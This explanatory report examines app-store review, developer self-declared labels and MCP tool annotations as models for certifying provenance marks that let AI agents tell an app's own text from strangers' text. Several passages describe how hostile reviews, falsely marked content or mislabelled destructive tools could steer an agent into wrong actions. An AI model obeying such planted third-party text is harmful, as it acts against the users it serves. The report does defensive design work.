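Apple's *About App Store security* describes several layers of review for new apps and updates. Software scans each submission for known malware. People check that the description and screenshots are accurate, and that the app doesn't ask for sensitive data it doesn't need. Apple also uses AI to compare apps with one another and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers know where to look.

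After release, Apple relies partly on user complaints, which can expose an app that hid its behaviour from reviewers. Apple removes dangerous apps immediately and can warn the people who downloaded them. For other violations, it works with the developer on a fix. It concedes that these measures alone "can never be perfect".

The developer prepares much of what the reviewer sees. If an app has a login, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require the developer to supply a demo account or, with Apple's approval, a demo mode. The developer must also switch on the app's servers for the review and describe every new feature in a note. Reviewers could hardly work without this help, but a dishonest developer can use it to recognise the reviewer's account and send it harmless screens.

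Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in Google Play, its Android store, and keeps checking apps after publication. Its human reviewers use generative AI models to find malicious patterns faster. Before submitting an app, developers can run some checks that catch simple faults, such as a broken link to a privacy policy.

### Two million rejections

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* has exact figures for the year, while Google gives only a few rounded ones.

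| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Rejected or blocked | 2,093,244 submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
| Approved after a rejection | 387,087 submissions | Not given |
| Removed from the store | 166,899 apps | Not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions, but many of those it rejected were not dangerous. It cited its performance rules 1,354,418 times and its safety rules 151,159 times. The performance rules cover crashes and unfinished apps as well as hidden features. Apple also removed apps for different reasons, 90,608 for fraud and another 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps.

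Nobody can work out from these counts how much reviewers miss. If developers submit B bad apps and reviewers catch C of them, then:

miss rate = (B − C) / B

Apple publishes a rough count of the bad submissions its reviewers catch, but nobody knows how many bad submissions developers send. Suppose reviewers caught 2 million. The miss rate would be about 5% if developers had sent 2.1 million and 50% if they had sent 4 million, but Apple would report the same number of rejections in both cases.

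Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that the number of apps Google blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million. Google attributes the fall to deterrence, but the count would also fall if review missed more bad apps. Apple's rejections rose from 1.9 million in 2024, which heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* presents as a sign of growing danger. Rejections would also rise if developers submitted more apps, and Apple reports a surge in submissions driven by AI development tools.

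### What got through

Apple's removals give a minimum for the number of deceptive apps that review misses. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for what it calls bait-and-switch. Developers had got these apps approved as ordinary games or utilities, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed them to commit financial fraud. That is equal to about 2.7% of the apps in the store. In the same year, reviewers rejected just over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but Apple seems to discover more of this kind of deception after approval than before it.

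Apple does not report how long the 59,000 apps stayed in the store or how many people they defrauded. In 2025, it kept about 11,500 deceptive apps off its charts and nearly 7,800 out of its search results. These apps had already reached the store, so users can't assume that an app is trustworthy because it is listed there.

Outside investigators have found apps that Apple and Google missed. Many recent cases involve "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn photos of real people into sexual images without their consent. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of these apps in the App Store in January 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). In April, the group reported that Apple's search suggestions and ads were directing users to them.

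*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) says that 38 nudify apps found earlier in 2026 across the Apple App Store and Google Play had a combined 483 million downloads. Gangwar adds that reports of harmful apps in both stores appear every few months, including one in October about a fake Chrome browser in Google Play.

In November 2026, researchers uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like harmless tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. Because the total combines apps and websites, we can't use it to calculate the share of such apps that review misses. The case does show that a developer can repeat the same trick many times before anyone notices.

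### Apple's rule against changes after approval

Apple revised its App Store guidelines on 16 October 2026. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), the new guideline 2.5.19 targets cases where developers misstate an app's purpose during review and unlock something else after approval, such as a nudify function. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer from its programme.

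Rule 2.3.1 of Apple's April 2026 guidelines already bans "any hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and allows expulsion for serious or repeated violations. Apple said in its October announcement that the store already prohibited bait-and-switch apps. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, quotes that statement in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* and objects that a stricter guideline doesn't help reviewers detect anything. Tsai argues that app review can only punish this kind of deception after it happens.

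The 2025 figures support that view. Apple closed 192,702 developer accounts for fraud that year, so the threat of expulsion was real, but it still had to remove 59,000 apps that had changed after approval. The new rule may make penalties easier to justify, but there is little reason to expect it to help catch such apps sooner.

Heavier penalties can also hit honest developers. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, on a developer whose account Apple closed without naming an app, version or date in its letter. Apple reinstated 499 of the 10,127 developers who appealed against a closure in 2025, and says most of the others had committed fraud. A developer who accidentally mislabelled a comment box would need to know which screen was at fault and have time to correct it.

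For agents, the rule's main limit is that it covers only what developers add to their apps. A developer who removed provenance marks after approval might well break it, but a customer who posted a hostile review would not.

### A test with 615 forbidden voice apps

To measure directly what share of rule-breaking apps review misses, someone has to submit apps that are known to break the rules. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues did this with voice assistants between April 2019 and July 2020 for *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Outside developers can write small voice apps, called skills, for Amazon's Alexa, and could write similar ones, called actions, for Google Assistant. Both companies certified each app before publishing it.

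The researchers wrote 234 skills and 381 actions, each of which broke one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some included advertising or hateful remarks, and others asked for personal information such as a passport number. Five security researchers confirmed the violations. Most of the apps were very simple. Many gave a single reply and stopped, or asked for personal information in their first sentence, so a reviewer who opened them would see the problem.

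To protect the public, the researchers removed the forbidden content as soon as an app passed review. In the riskier cases, the app also carried a notice that it contained forbidden content for testing.

| | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

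Amazon eventually certified all 234 skills, 193 of them (82%) on the first attempt. The researchers then added a counter to the 41 rejected skills so that the forbidden reply came only after several sessions, for example after the fifth. Of these, 38 passed on the second attempt and the other three later. Google still rejected 233 actions after the same change.

Google was stricter, especially with apps for children, but the table may overstate how much its review would catch. Google rejected some actions because the spoken warning made them look like unfinished tests, and a real attacker would leave the warning out.

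Cheng and colleagues found several reasons for the misses:

- **Short tests.** Reviewers usually listened to fewer than three replies, so a developer could hide forbidden content a little deeper in the conversation.
- **Inconsistent decisions.** Amazon rejected one skill containing hate speech twice, for different stated reasons, and approved it on the third attempt with the same content.
- **No view of the code.** A skill runs on the developer's server, where reviewers could not inspect it.
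- **Trust in the developer's form.** Amazon's reviewers gave great weight to what developers declared about their own skills. In one skill for children, the reviewers typed in full names when it asked for them, then certified it although the form denied collecting personal information.

Amazon also failed to notice suspicious patterns. The researchers once submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from one account in ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

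The study also found that neither company required a new review when a developer changed the code on the server after approval. The researchers got certification for a children's skill that asked only for a first name, then changed the question and collected a full name. They tried this only among themselves, so no real user was affected.

Changing the question worked because the skill had been built from the start to accept several kinds of answer. A careful reviewer could have asked why a skill that needed a first name could also accept surnames and street names. Reviewers who know what to look for can therefore anticipate some later changes from the version under review.

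Rule-breaking apps from other developers had reached the public too. The team tested 755 of Alexa's 3,401 skills for children and found 31 that broke the rules, most often by asking for personal information. The team chose skills with a privacy policy or poor ratings, so the 4% rate does not apply to the whole store. It also tested all 114 of Google's actions for children and found one that broke the rules.

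Most users expected app review to catch more than it did. In the researchers' survey of 203 people, 71% of Alexa users trusted Amazon to detect inappropriate content, and 90% of Google Assistant users trusted Google to do so. This supports the earlier worry that people may stop watching an agent once they see that an app is certified.

Amazon told the researchers that it had since added more certification checks. Google promised to keep improving its process, removed the children's action that the team had found in its store and paid a reward for the reports. The researchers also noticed that Google had withdrawn a catch-all data type that had let an action store anything a user said. A second team analyzed 90,194 Alexa skills in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, presented in February 2021. Like the first team, it found that developers could change a skill's server code after approval, according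 to The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021).

These percentages are too old, and voice apps too different, to serve as estimates for phone apps today. Apple and Google can scan a phone app's code, and they now have much better AI to help them. The weakness involving servers is more likely to apply to phone apps, because much of the text on a shopping or delivery app's screen comes from a server, just as a skill's replies do.

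### One screen on one day

Even if a reviewer finds correct marks on every part of the Saffron House page, an hour later the restaurant may rename a dish or a customer may post a review, and the new text doesn't pass through the app store.

The developer can also change the screen after review. Many apps contain features that the developer turns on from a server, often for a small group of users first. Other apps display web pages, which the developer can rewrite at any time. If the developer turns on a box for customer questions but forgets to mark it as third-party content, the agent encounters a screen that no reviewer saw.

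Apple's second line of defence, removal after complaints, works poorly for this kind of fault because users would notice very few of the problems. A user who finds a nudify function can see what is wrong and report it. Someone whose agent bought the wrong dish may never learn that a hostile question caused it, and a missing mark doesn't show on the display.

### Could reviewers check only the marking code?

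Supporters of certification have a good reply to part of this. Reviewers need only check that the app puts the right mark on what strangers write, which they can do without reading it all.

Apple already regulates user-generated content this way. Its guideline 1.2 requires apps to have a way to filter objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Reviewers don't have to approve every post. Apple removed 241 apps under this guideline in 2025, so it enforces rules about mechanisms, but the figure doesn't show how well the filters in the remaining apps work.

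An app reviewer could test the marking code by posting a harmless customer review, opening the page from another account, and checking the accessibility tree for the third-party mark. If the app sets the mark according to where the text is stored, the next customer review will get the same mark, even if it contains an attack. Constantly changing content would then not prevent certification.

The test still has to reach every place where strangers' text can appear. Suppose an app has k such places and the developer has marked one of them as the app's own content. A reviewer who tests m places at random will miss the mistake with probability:

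1 − m/k

If a problem is in one of 40 places and a reviewer tests ten of them at random, the reviewer has a 75% chance of missing it. The voice app reviewers usually listened to fewer than three replies, so they took much the same risk.

If agents distrusted unmarked content by default, a missing mark would not expose them to an attack. Reviewers could then concentrate on text marked as the app's own and test whether outsiders can change it. They would need an account for each kind of outsider. A reviewer with a customer's account can't edit a menu or buy an advertisement, so the delivery company would also have to lend the reviewer a restaurant's account and an advertiser's account.

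A passed test also holds only until the tested code changes. If the mark is fixed in the installed app, the developer can't change it without submitting an update for the store to review. If the server sends the mark with the text, the developer can relabel every user review as app content without updating the app.

A platform could close much of this gap by supplying a standard component that displays user reviews and messages and marks them as third-party content in a way the server can't override. App reviewers could then use software to check that the app contains the component, and look more closely at any update that removes it. This would work well for an honest developer whose screens are part of the installed app. It would not cover web pages shown inside the app, because the developer can replace the whole page from the server.

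It also would not stop a dishonest developer, who could display a paid review in an ordinary text box marked as the app's own. The skills that gave their forbidden reply only after the fifth session got past Amazon's reviewers with a simple counter. A developer could just as easily have an app show correct marks for its first week and false ones afterward.

Checking the marking code is worth doing, but the platform has to repeat the check on the live app, using accounts that the developer can't recognise. Google already rechecks published apps, though it doesn't say how often. If a platform tests every 30 days and a mark breaks at a random moment, agents will rely on the wrong mark for 15 days on average, even if the test catches every fault.

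## Do developers label their apps accurately?

Developers would write most provenance marks themselves, and they already declare other things about their apps. Android requires them to list the permissions an app needs, Apple and Google require them to describe what data the app collects, and screen readers rely on them to describe buttons that have no text. Researchers have audited all three kinds of declaration and found that developers were most accurate where a mistake broke the app and least accurate where nobody would notice it.

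### Permissions that apps didn't need

An Android app cannot read the user's contacts unless its developer has declared the matching permission. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, checked whether developers declared more permissions than their apps needed. Their tool, Stowaway, listed the system functions an app could call, worked out which permissions those functions required, and compared the result with the developer's list. In an automated run on 900 apps, it flagged 323 (35.8%) for at least one unneeded permission. The researchers checked by hand the permissions it flagged in a sample of 40 other apps and found that 7% were needed.

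Among the apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unneeded permissions had just one, and 94% had four or fewer. Many developers had misunderstood when an app needs a permission. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Google's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 functions, while the researchers found 1,259 that needed one, so developers guessed or copied advice from message boards.

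Some developers may have requested unnecessary permissions on purpose. At the time, an app lost automatic updating if an update requested a new permission, so developers had a reason to ask for everything at the start. Felt and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most developers were trying to request only what they needed.

Developers who forgot to request a permission found out quickly because part of the app stopped working, but those who requested too many saw no problem. Provenance marks would produce the same imbalance if agents distrusted unmarked content. If a developer forgot to mark a "Pay" button, agents wouldn't use it, and the developer would lose sales until someone fixed it. Marking customer reviews as "app" content is a more dangerous mistake, but it would break nothing and could remain for years.

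### Apps that got around the permission system

Even a declaration that the operating system enforces can fail if an app finds another route to the data. For *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) ran 88,113 apps from Google Play and recorded the data the apps sent over the network. They looked for data that an app had no permission to obtain, then reverse-engineered the code to see how the app had obtained it.

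The researchers observed only a few dozen apps getting data without the required permission, but many more contained the code to do it. 42 apps built with Unity, a game engine, sent the phone's network hardware address to Unity's servers without permission. The same code was in 12,408 apps, though most of those did have the permission. Code libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, hid the phone's unique identity number in a file on its memory card. Apps with permission to access the number wrote it there, and apps without permission could then read it. The researchers saw 13 apps do this and found the code in 159.

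Shutterfly may not have meant to track anyone when its photo app sent the company's servers the location data stored in users' pictures. The behavior of an advertising library from the company OpenX is harder to excuse. The library first used Android's permitted method to request the address of the user's Wi-Fi router, which can reveal where the user is. It read the address from an unprotected system file only after that request was refused.

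Much of the offending code came from outside suppliers' libraries, and developers who used them may not have known what the code did. Developers would have a similar problem with provenance marks, since many apps get their advertisements and some other content through other companies' code.

### A permission that outgrew its purpose

Android's accessibility permission lets an app read other apps' screens and tap their buttons. Google created it to help people with disabilities. *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (Kalysch, Bove and Müller, 2018) examined the 1,100 most downloaded apps in Google Play and found 59 services that used the permission. Most were for security or for automating tasks, and few were meant for disabled users. Criminals also wanted the permission, and one malicious app in Google Play told users it needed it to work properly.

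Android warns users before they switch on an accessibility service, but the wording depends on what the developer has declared. Kalysch and colleagues built a test service that could do more than TalkBack, Google's screen reader. TalkBack's warning mentioned passwords and credit card numbers, but the test service's warning did not, because the researchers had avoided the setting that triggers this sentence and obtained the same information another way.

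In November 2017, Google planned to make developers explain how their accessibility services helped disabled people, or risk removal from the store. Users of password managers and anti-theft apps objected, and Google ended the effort early. It has since adopted the narrower rule described earlier, under which it rejects apps that falsely call themselves accessibility tools. A platform that required provenance marks could meet the same resistance if the first apps to fail were popular.

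### Privacy labels

A privacy label in an app store summarizes what data an app collects and what the developer does with it. Apple introduced its labels in December 2020, and Google's version, the Data Safety section, became mandatory in July 2022. In both stores, developers fill in the labels themselves.

Researchers have checked these labels in two ways. One is to run the apps and compare the labels with what the apps do. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for iPhone apps, *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) for Android apps, and *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) for Apple Vision Pro apps.

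Others compared each app's label with its privacy policy. The Mozilla Foundation did this by hand in a 2023 audit that *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises. Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, and Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, used language models to do so for thousands of apps.

| Audit | Apps | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
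| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 5,102 iPhone apps | Data the apps sent | 67% had a wrong or incomplete label |
| Mozilla, 2023 | 40 top Android apps | Privacy policy | Almost 80% had an inconsistent label |
| Arkalakis and colleagues, 2024 | Almost 5,000 Android apps | Data the apps read and sent | 81% had a wrong or incomplete label |
| Silva and colleagues, 2026 | 7,770 Android games and 1,711 other apps | Privacy policy | 53% of games and 61% of other apps had discrepancies |
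| Khatun and Bello, 2026 | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policy | More than 90% had at least one inconsistency |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2026 | 324 Vision Pro apps | Data the apps sent | 58% had a fault in the label, the policy or a related file |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues started with 366,685 apps and narrowed them down partly by looking for labels that contradicted the privacy policy, so 67% is too high for the store as a whole. The Vision Pro figure is probably too low, because each test lasted only 20 minutes and 77 of the 324 apps sent no data in that time. Of the 247 that did, 76% had a fault.

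The headline figure of 81% from Arkalakis and colleagues rests on a stricter standard than Google's. They counted any undisclosed data that an app read, while Google asks developers to declare only data that leaves the phone, and exempts some of that. Their figure for undisclosed sharing, 43.1% of apps, is better evidence of false labels because it is based on data they saw leaving the phone. However, Google exempts some sharing too, such as transfers to a company that processes data for the developer.

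When a label and a policy disagree, either could be wrong. Many developers use one policy for several apps, so it may mention data that a particular app never accesses. Silva and colleagues found shared policies for 64.9% of the games. They also searched the games' code for places where an app could obtain sensitive data. The policies covered 66.8% of these places and the labels covered 36.4%, which suggests that the labels are usually less complete than the policies.

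Even with these corrections, faulty labels are common, and they persist. Arkalakis and colleagues found the same problems a year after Google made the labels mandatory, and Khatun and Bello collected the apps they studied in August and September 2025, three years after the deadline.

### Mistakes or concealment?

Several of these audits looked for the causes of inaccurate labels, and most of what they found looks like error or neglect, though none measured intent. App developers often include libraries from other companies, for example to count users or show advertisements, and the stores hold the developer responsible for declaring what those libraries collect. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 such companies gave developers on filling in Apple's label. The advice was wrong in nine cases, incomplete in four and too vague in one. One company, Flurry, collected precise locations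 from 76 apps but did not tell developers to declare location data, so a developer who followed its advice would have published a false label.

The Vision Pro study supports the same conclusion. Outside companies received most of the data flows missing from privacy policies, and only 9.1% went to the app's own developer. Apple reproduced and confirmed the findings. Xiong and colleagues wrote to 119 developers and heard back from ten. Two agreed to correct or clarify their declarations, and four said they had relied on what the library's supplier told them. Others argued that a broad heading such as "Diagnostics" already covered the data. Developers with something to hide were presumably less likely to reply, so the ten answers are weak evidence about them.

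Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, surveyed 41 Android developers, most of whom had filled in Google's form. About 37% did not sort their app's data into Google's categories at all, and 39% did it by hand. Fewer than 10% used an outside tool. One developer wrote, "My app is simple, so no need to care about this". The study also covered 172 online discussions, in which developers worried about rejection and struggled with Google's definitions.

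Some developers also declare more data collection than their apps carry out. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2024), which covers 1.1 million Android apps, found both over- and under-reporting. A developer trying to hide data collection has no reason to exaggerate it, so the over-reporting is probably due to confusion or caution.

There are signs that some inaccurate labels are deliberate. In the Android study, 41% of discrepancies came from the app's own code, which its developer should understand. Most apps that had a faulty label and asked for consent ignored the user's choice. The developers of 23 Vision Pro apps declared no tracking, but the apps sent data to known tracking companies. Carelessness could explain some of these cases, but it is a weaker excuse for getting a yes-or-no declaration wrong.

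Mistaken provenance marks need different remedies from deliberately false ones. Better tools and clearer rules can help a developer who doesn't know that a library displays strangers' text, but they won't stop one who knowingly marks paid reviews as the app's own. The audits suggest that a platform should expect some of both.

### Accessibility labels

Provenance marks most resemble the descriptions that developers write for screen readers, because developers attach both to individual elements. A screen reader can read out a button that says "Pay". But if a button shows only a picture of a shopping basket, a blind user may hear nothing useful unless the developer supplies a short description.

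*Unblind Your Apps* (2020) covers 10,408 Android apps. More than 77% of them had at least one picture button without a description, and popular apps did no better than unpopular ones. This measure is strict, since it includes apps that were missing only one description.

In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted individual elements instead. They used two large collections of Android screens that researchers train agents on, one from 2017 and one from 2024. For each collection, they divided the number of elements that had a description by the number that needed one.

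| Type of element | Described, 2017 collection | Described, 2024 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 45.3% | 72.3% |
| Images | 9.6% | 58.4% |
| Text fields, checkboxes and switches | 2.2% | 27.2% |
| All elements that needed a description | 17.7% | 57.3% |

Apps in the newer collection are much better labeled, but the researchers warn against reading this as progress over time. The 2017 collection broadly sampled more than 9,300 free apps. The 2024 collection covers far fewer apps, chosen because people could carry out tasks in them, and these were probably better maintained. Some of the undescribed images in both collections were decorative and needed no description, so the true coverage is somewhat higher than measured.

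Even in the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Developers did worst on the controls where users enter information, and a wrong guess by an agent there can do harm. They labeled only 27.2% of these controls, or 31.0% if the hint text inside empty fields counts as a label.

Higher-rated apps did not have more complete descriptions. In the 2017 collection, apps with fewer than 3.5 stars had descriptions for 19.4% of the elements that needed them, and apps with more than 4.5 stars had descriptions for 17.6%. Most users never notice a missing description, so they don't penalize the developer for it. They would be even less likely to notice a missing provenance mark, because only agents would read such marks.

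In the 2017 collection, 10.3% of descriptions were useless because they just said something like "image" or "button", repeated an internal code name, or consisted of a single character or number. The share in the 2024 collection was 2.0%. Developers facing a new rule on provenance marks could similarly give every element on a screen the same mark, and a checker that only looked for missing marks would pass the screen.

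Marking each element separately also gives developers many chances to make mistakes. If an app has 20 places where strangers' text can appear, and its developer has a 95% chance of marking each one correctly, the chance that all 20 are right is 36% (0.95²⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. A single error matters more here than in accessibility labeling, because a blind user can work around one bad description in 20, while an attacker can search for the one wrong mark and exploit it.

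Apple began letting developers list an app's accessibility features on its store page in 2025. No large audit of these declarations seems to exist yet.

### Screen protection that developers must switch on

Developers could also protect their screens from other apps, but few did. Android offers a flag called FLAG_SECURE, which blacks out a window in screenshots and recordings. In their 2018 study, Kalysch and colleagues found that 72 of the 1,100 popular apps (6.5%) used it. Only 59 apps (5.4%) disabled or filtered the information that lets accessibility services follow what the user types. The apps that took precautions were mostly in finance, where a stolen password can cost users money.

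Developers who took extra precautions often got them wrong. Ten apps had their own keyboards, which can keep a spying app from recording a password, but only two of them resisted both screen recording and spying through accessibility services.

These figures are eight years old, and there seems to be no comparable count for accessibilityDataSensitive, the newer label that hides an element from most apps with accessibility access. But they suggest that many developers may not use provenance marks if the marks are optional. More than nine in ten of these apps did not use the flag, even though protecting a login screen is in the developer's own interest.

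### What raised compliance

In the same 2018 study, a default set by Google protected more apps than developers' own efforts did. Many apps display their login page through WebView, Android's component for web pages. In Android 7, WebView hid every character of a password from accessibility services. This protected 144 of the apps from one of the researchers' attacks, while developers had taken action in 59. When Android 8 dropped the behaviour, the login pages of those 144 apps leaked passwords again.

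Enforcement by software also works for problems that software can detect. Apple's build errors, described earlier, stop developers from weakening the rules for a locked phone. The privacy manifest, a file in which developers declare an app's practices to Apple in a form that software can read, shows the limits of this approach. Xiong and colleagues found that 84 of the 324 Vision Pro apps had a manifest. All 84 gave reasons for using certain sensitive system functions, but only 30 declared what data they collected. Software can find a function call in the app's code and check whether the reason is missing. It can't easily determine from the code everything that the app will later send to a server, which may be why developers gave reasons more consistently than they declared data collection.

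The most reliable declarations are generated automatically. Arkalakis and colleagues note that Google Play generates its list of an app's permissions from the same file that Android uses to enforce them. Apple's App Privacy Report, available since 2021, similarly records what apps do on the user's phone. According to *A Big Step Forward?* (2025), this avoids relying on labels that may be wrong.

Software can also guess a missing label. *Unblind Your Apps* proposes a model that predicts a description of a picture button from its image. This suits accessibility because the picture usually shows what the button does. The wording of a text, however, doesn't reliably show who wrote it, and an attacker can imitate the app's style. In the test by Seip and colleagues described earlier, a model missed much of the strangers' text it was supposed to identify. Such a model could warn a developer about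 a suspicious mark, but it should not decide that text is trustworthy.

Deadlines get developers to submit something when platforms threaten to remove apps that miss them. In May 2023, ten months after Google's deadline, only 46.8% of apps reported any data in the Data Safety section, according to a count cited in *KeyDroid* (2025). About a year later, the share of apps with a label had risen markedly but was still well short of what Google required. Google can block an app's updates or remove it from the store if its label is wrong.

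But a deadline does much less to make labels accurate, because the quickest way to meet it is to declare that the app collects no data. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) looked at 573,000 Android apps and found that only 42.3% of those with a label declared collecting any data. Some of the others really do collect nothing, but the researchers suggest that many developers don't understand what the libraries in their apps collect.

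### Which of these would work for provenance marks?

Safe defaults are the most promising option. A platform could have agents distrust unmarked text, and it could build the marks into its standard components for reviews and messages. Most developers would then get correct marks when they next updated their apps, just as WebView once protected login pages without any action by their developers.

The platform could also generate many of the "app" marks automatically. Text such as "Add to basket" is usually part of the installed app, and the software that builds the app can record this. Text that arrives from a server may come from anyone, so the same software would leave it as third-party content. On the Saffron House page, this would correctly separate the buttons from the menu and the reviews without any work from the developer.

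The rule would sometimes make agents too cautious. Delivery companies also send their own text from the server, such as service notices and the names of new features. Agents would distrust this text and might ask the user for approval more often than necessary. Developers would want a way to mark the text as their own, and some would use it too freely, as they did with permissions in 2011. The build could fail unless they named the source each time they marked text. This would prevent them from marking a whole screen with one line of code, but it could not check that the source they named was correct.

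A deadline would still be useful for apps whose developers draw their own text boxes or display web pages, because the platform's components don't cover those parts. The record of privacy labels suggests that the platform should set the deadline only after the defaults and tools are ready. Otherwise, many developers will choose whichever mark gets the app approved fastest. If the tools come first, developers will need to write marks by hand only for the exceptions, and testers can concentrate on those.

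## Who could certify interfaces, and how would they test them?

Those testers could work for the platform, an accredited laboratory, or an AI company that runs a directory of tools. Developers could instead declare that their own apps meet a standards body's requirements. All four arrangements already exist for apps or for the tools that agents call.

A platform is well equipped to test interfaces because it builds the accessibility tree, can read an app's installed code and can expel a developer who cheats. But Amazon's approval of all 234 rule-breaking voice skills shows how little a platform's review can catch. A platform with its own apps or assistant also has an interest in which apps pass.

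### Laboratories that developers pay

The App Defense Alliance is the closest working model for outside testing. Google, Meta and Microsoft back it, and it belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Eight authorised laboratories test mobile apps against a published security standard, and apps that pass earn the Alliance's MASA certificate. The Alliance's public directory opened in May 2026 with 45 certified apps.

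According to the App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels*, both levels of the certificate have the same requirements and differ only in how they are checked. At the lower level, a laboratory scans the app, and the developer answers a questionnaire and supplies evidence. This takes the laboratory about eight hours and costs $500. At the upper level, the laboratory checks every requirement by hand, which takes about 32 hours and costs $3,000 to $6,000. The developer arranges payment with the laboratory. One laboratory, TAC Security, advertises the upper level for one app at $2,700, half its list price.

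According to the App Defense Alliance's *AL2*, upper-level testing uses the public version of the app from Google Play, so the developer can't send the laboratory a specially prepared copy. When the app passes, the laboratory reports to Google, and the developer can show a badge in the app's Data Safety section. The Alliance has also chosen TrustCB, an independent certification body, to provide certification at this level, which should keep the laboratory that the developer pays from having the final say.

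The certificate lasts a year. According to the App Defense Alliance's *MASA Requirements*, laboratories scan certified apps at random during that year, and a developer has 90 days to fix a problem before losing the certificate. This is fair to a developer who made a mistake, but a dishonest one could profit from a false label until a scan found it, correct it within 90 days and keep the certificate.

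Few developers seem to want a voluntary certificate. The Alliance's directory opened with 45 apps, while Apple's store alone has about 2.2 million.

### Directories run by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of outside tools that their assistants can call. These tools are structured actions rather than screens, but both companies require developers to label what each tool does, much as effect labels would describe what a button does.

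OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require three yes-or-no labels on every tool. A tool is "read-only" if it retrieves or calculates something without changing anything. It is "destructive" if it might delete, overwrite or cancel something, or do anything else irreversible. It is "open-world" if it deals with public or open-ended sources, such as the web. The guidelines add that being able to undo an action does not by itself make it non-destructive. A delivery company therefore couldn't label "Pay" non-destructive merely because it gives refunds.

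OpenAI's software reviews the labels, and developers can appeal if it flags one. They no longer have to justify each label in writing. OpenAI also forbids general-purpose tools that can carry out actions the developer hasn't listed separately, since reviewers would never see those actions.

Anthropic also requires labels and rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, because no single label could describe it. Anthropic says missing labels account for 30% of rejections.

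By default, Anthropic scans a new submission automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. Reviewers try out every tool only for the listings that Anthropic selects for its "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that even this label "isn't a security audit". Developers can change their tools afterwards without resubmitting them, and Anthropic schedules no further review. However, Anthropic charges nothing for a listing, so it loses no fee by turning a developer away.

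Both companies also ban tools that transfer money. For most purchases, OpenAI requires tools to send users to the seller's website to pay. A ban is simpler than certifying the riskiest actions, but it can't protect users of an agent that operates screens, because that agent can open a banking app even if the app isn't listed.

No published audit seems to cover the accuracy of the labels in either directory.

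### Labels that nobody checks

The labels in both directories come from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In March 2026, its maintainers described the labels as "hints" that agent makers should not rely on unless they trust the developer, because a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. An agent should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

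The standard also has an open registry where developers publish servers (programs that offer tools). Researchers have audited the labels there, and the results show what happens when developers declare conformity without a test.

Many developers leave the labels out. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and got 195 of them to run. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 58.8% had no safety labels, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. On every server, either all the tools had labels or none did, so the developers who left labels out probably never used them, rather than forgetting a few.

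Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found labels on 74.0% of 98,291 tools. But one publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and fully labeled every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share with labels was 52.8%. A certifier that counted labels would have taken one company's template as evidence that many publishers were careful.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, compared labels with the tools' code. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own. Among the destructive tools that their software flagged, 5.4% had no confirmation step and were wrongly labelled read-only or non-destructive, which is worse than having no label. The figure is at least 10.6% when the destructive tools that the software missed are included.

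Correct labels would often have made no difference. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source programs that connect models to tools, and in 39 of them, labeling a tool destructive changed nothing. If the applications among these programs asked the user about every tool without a "safe" label, users would catch most of the destructive calls. But the share of harmless tools that triggered a question, among those the software had flagged as possibly destructive, would also rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

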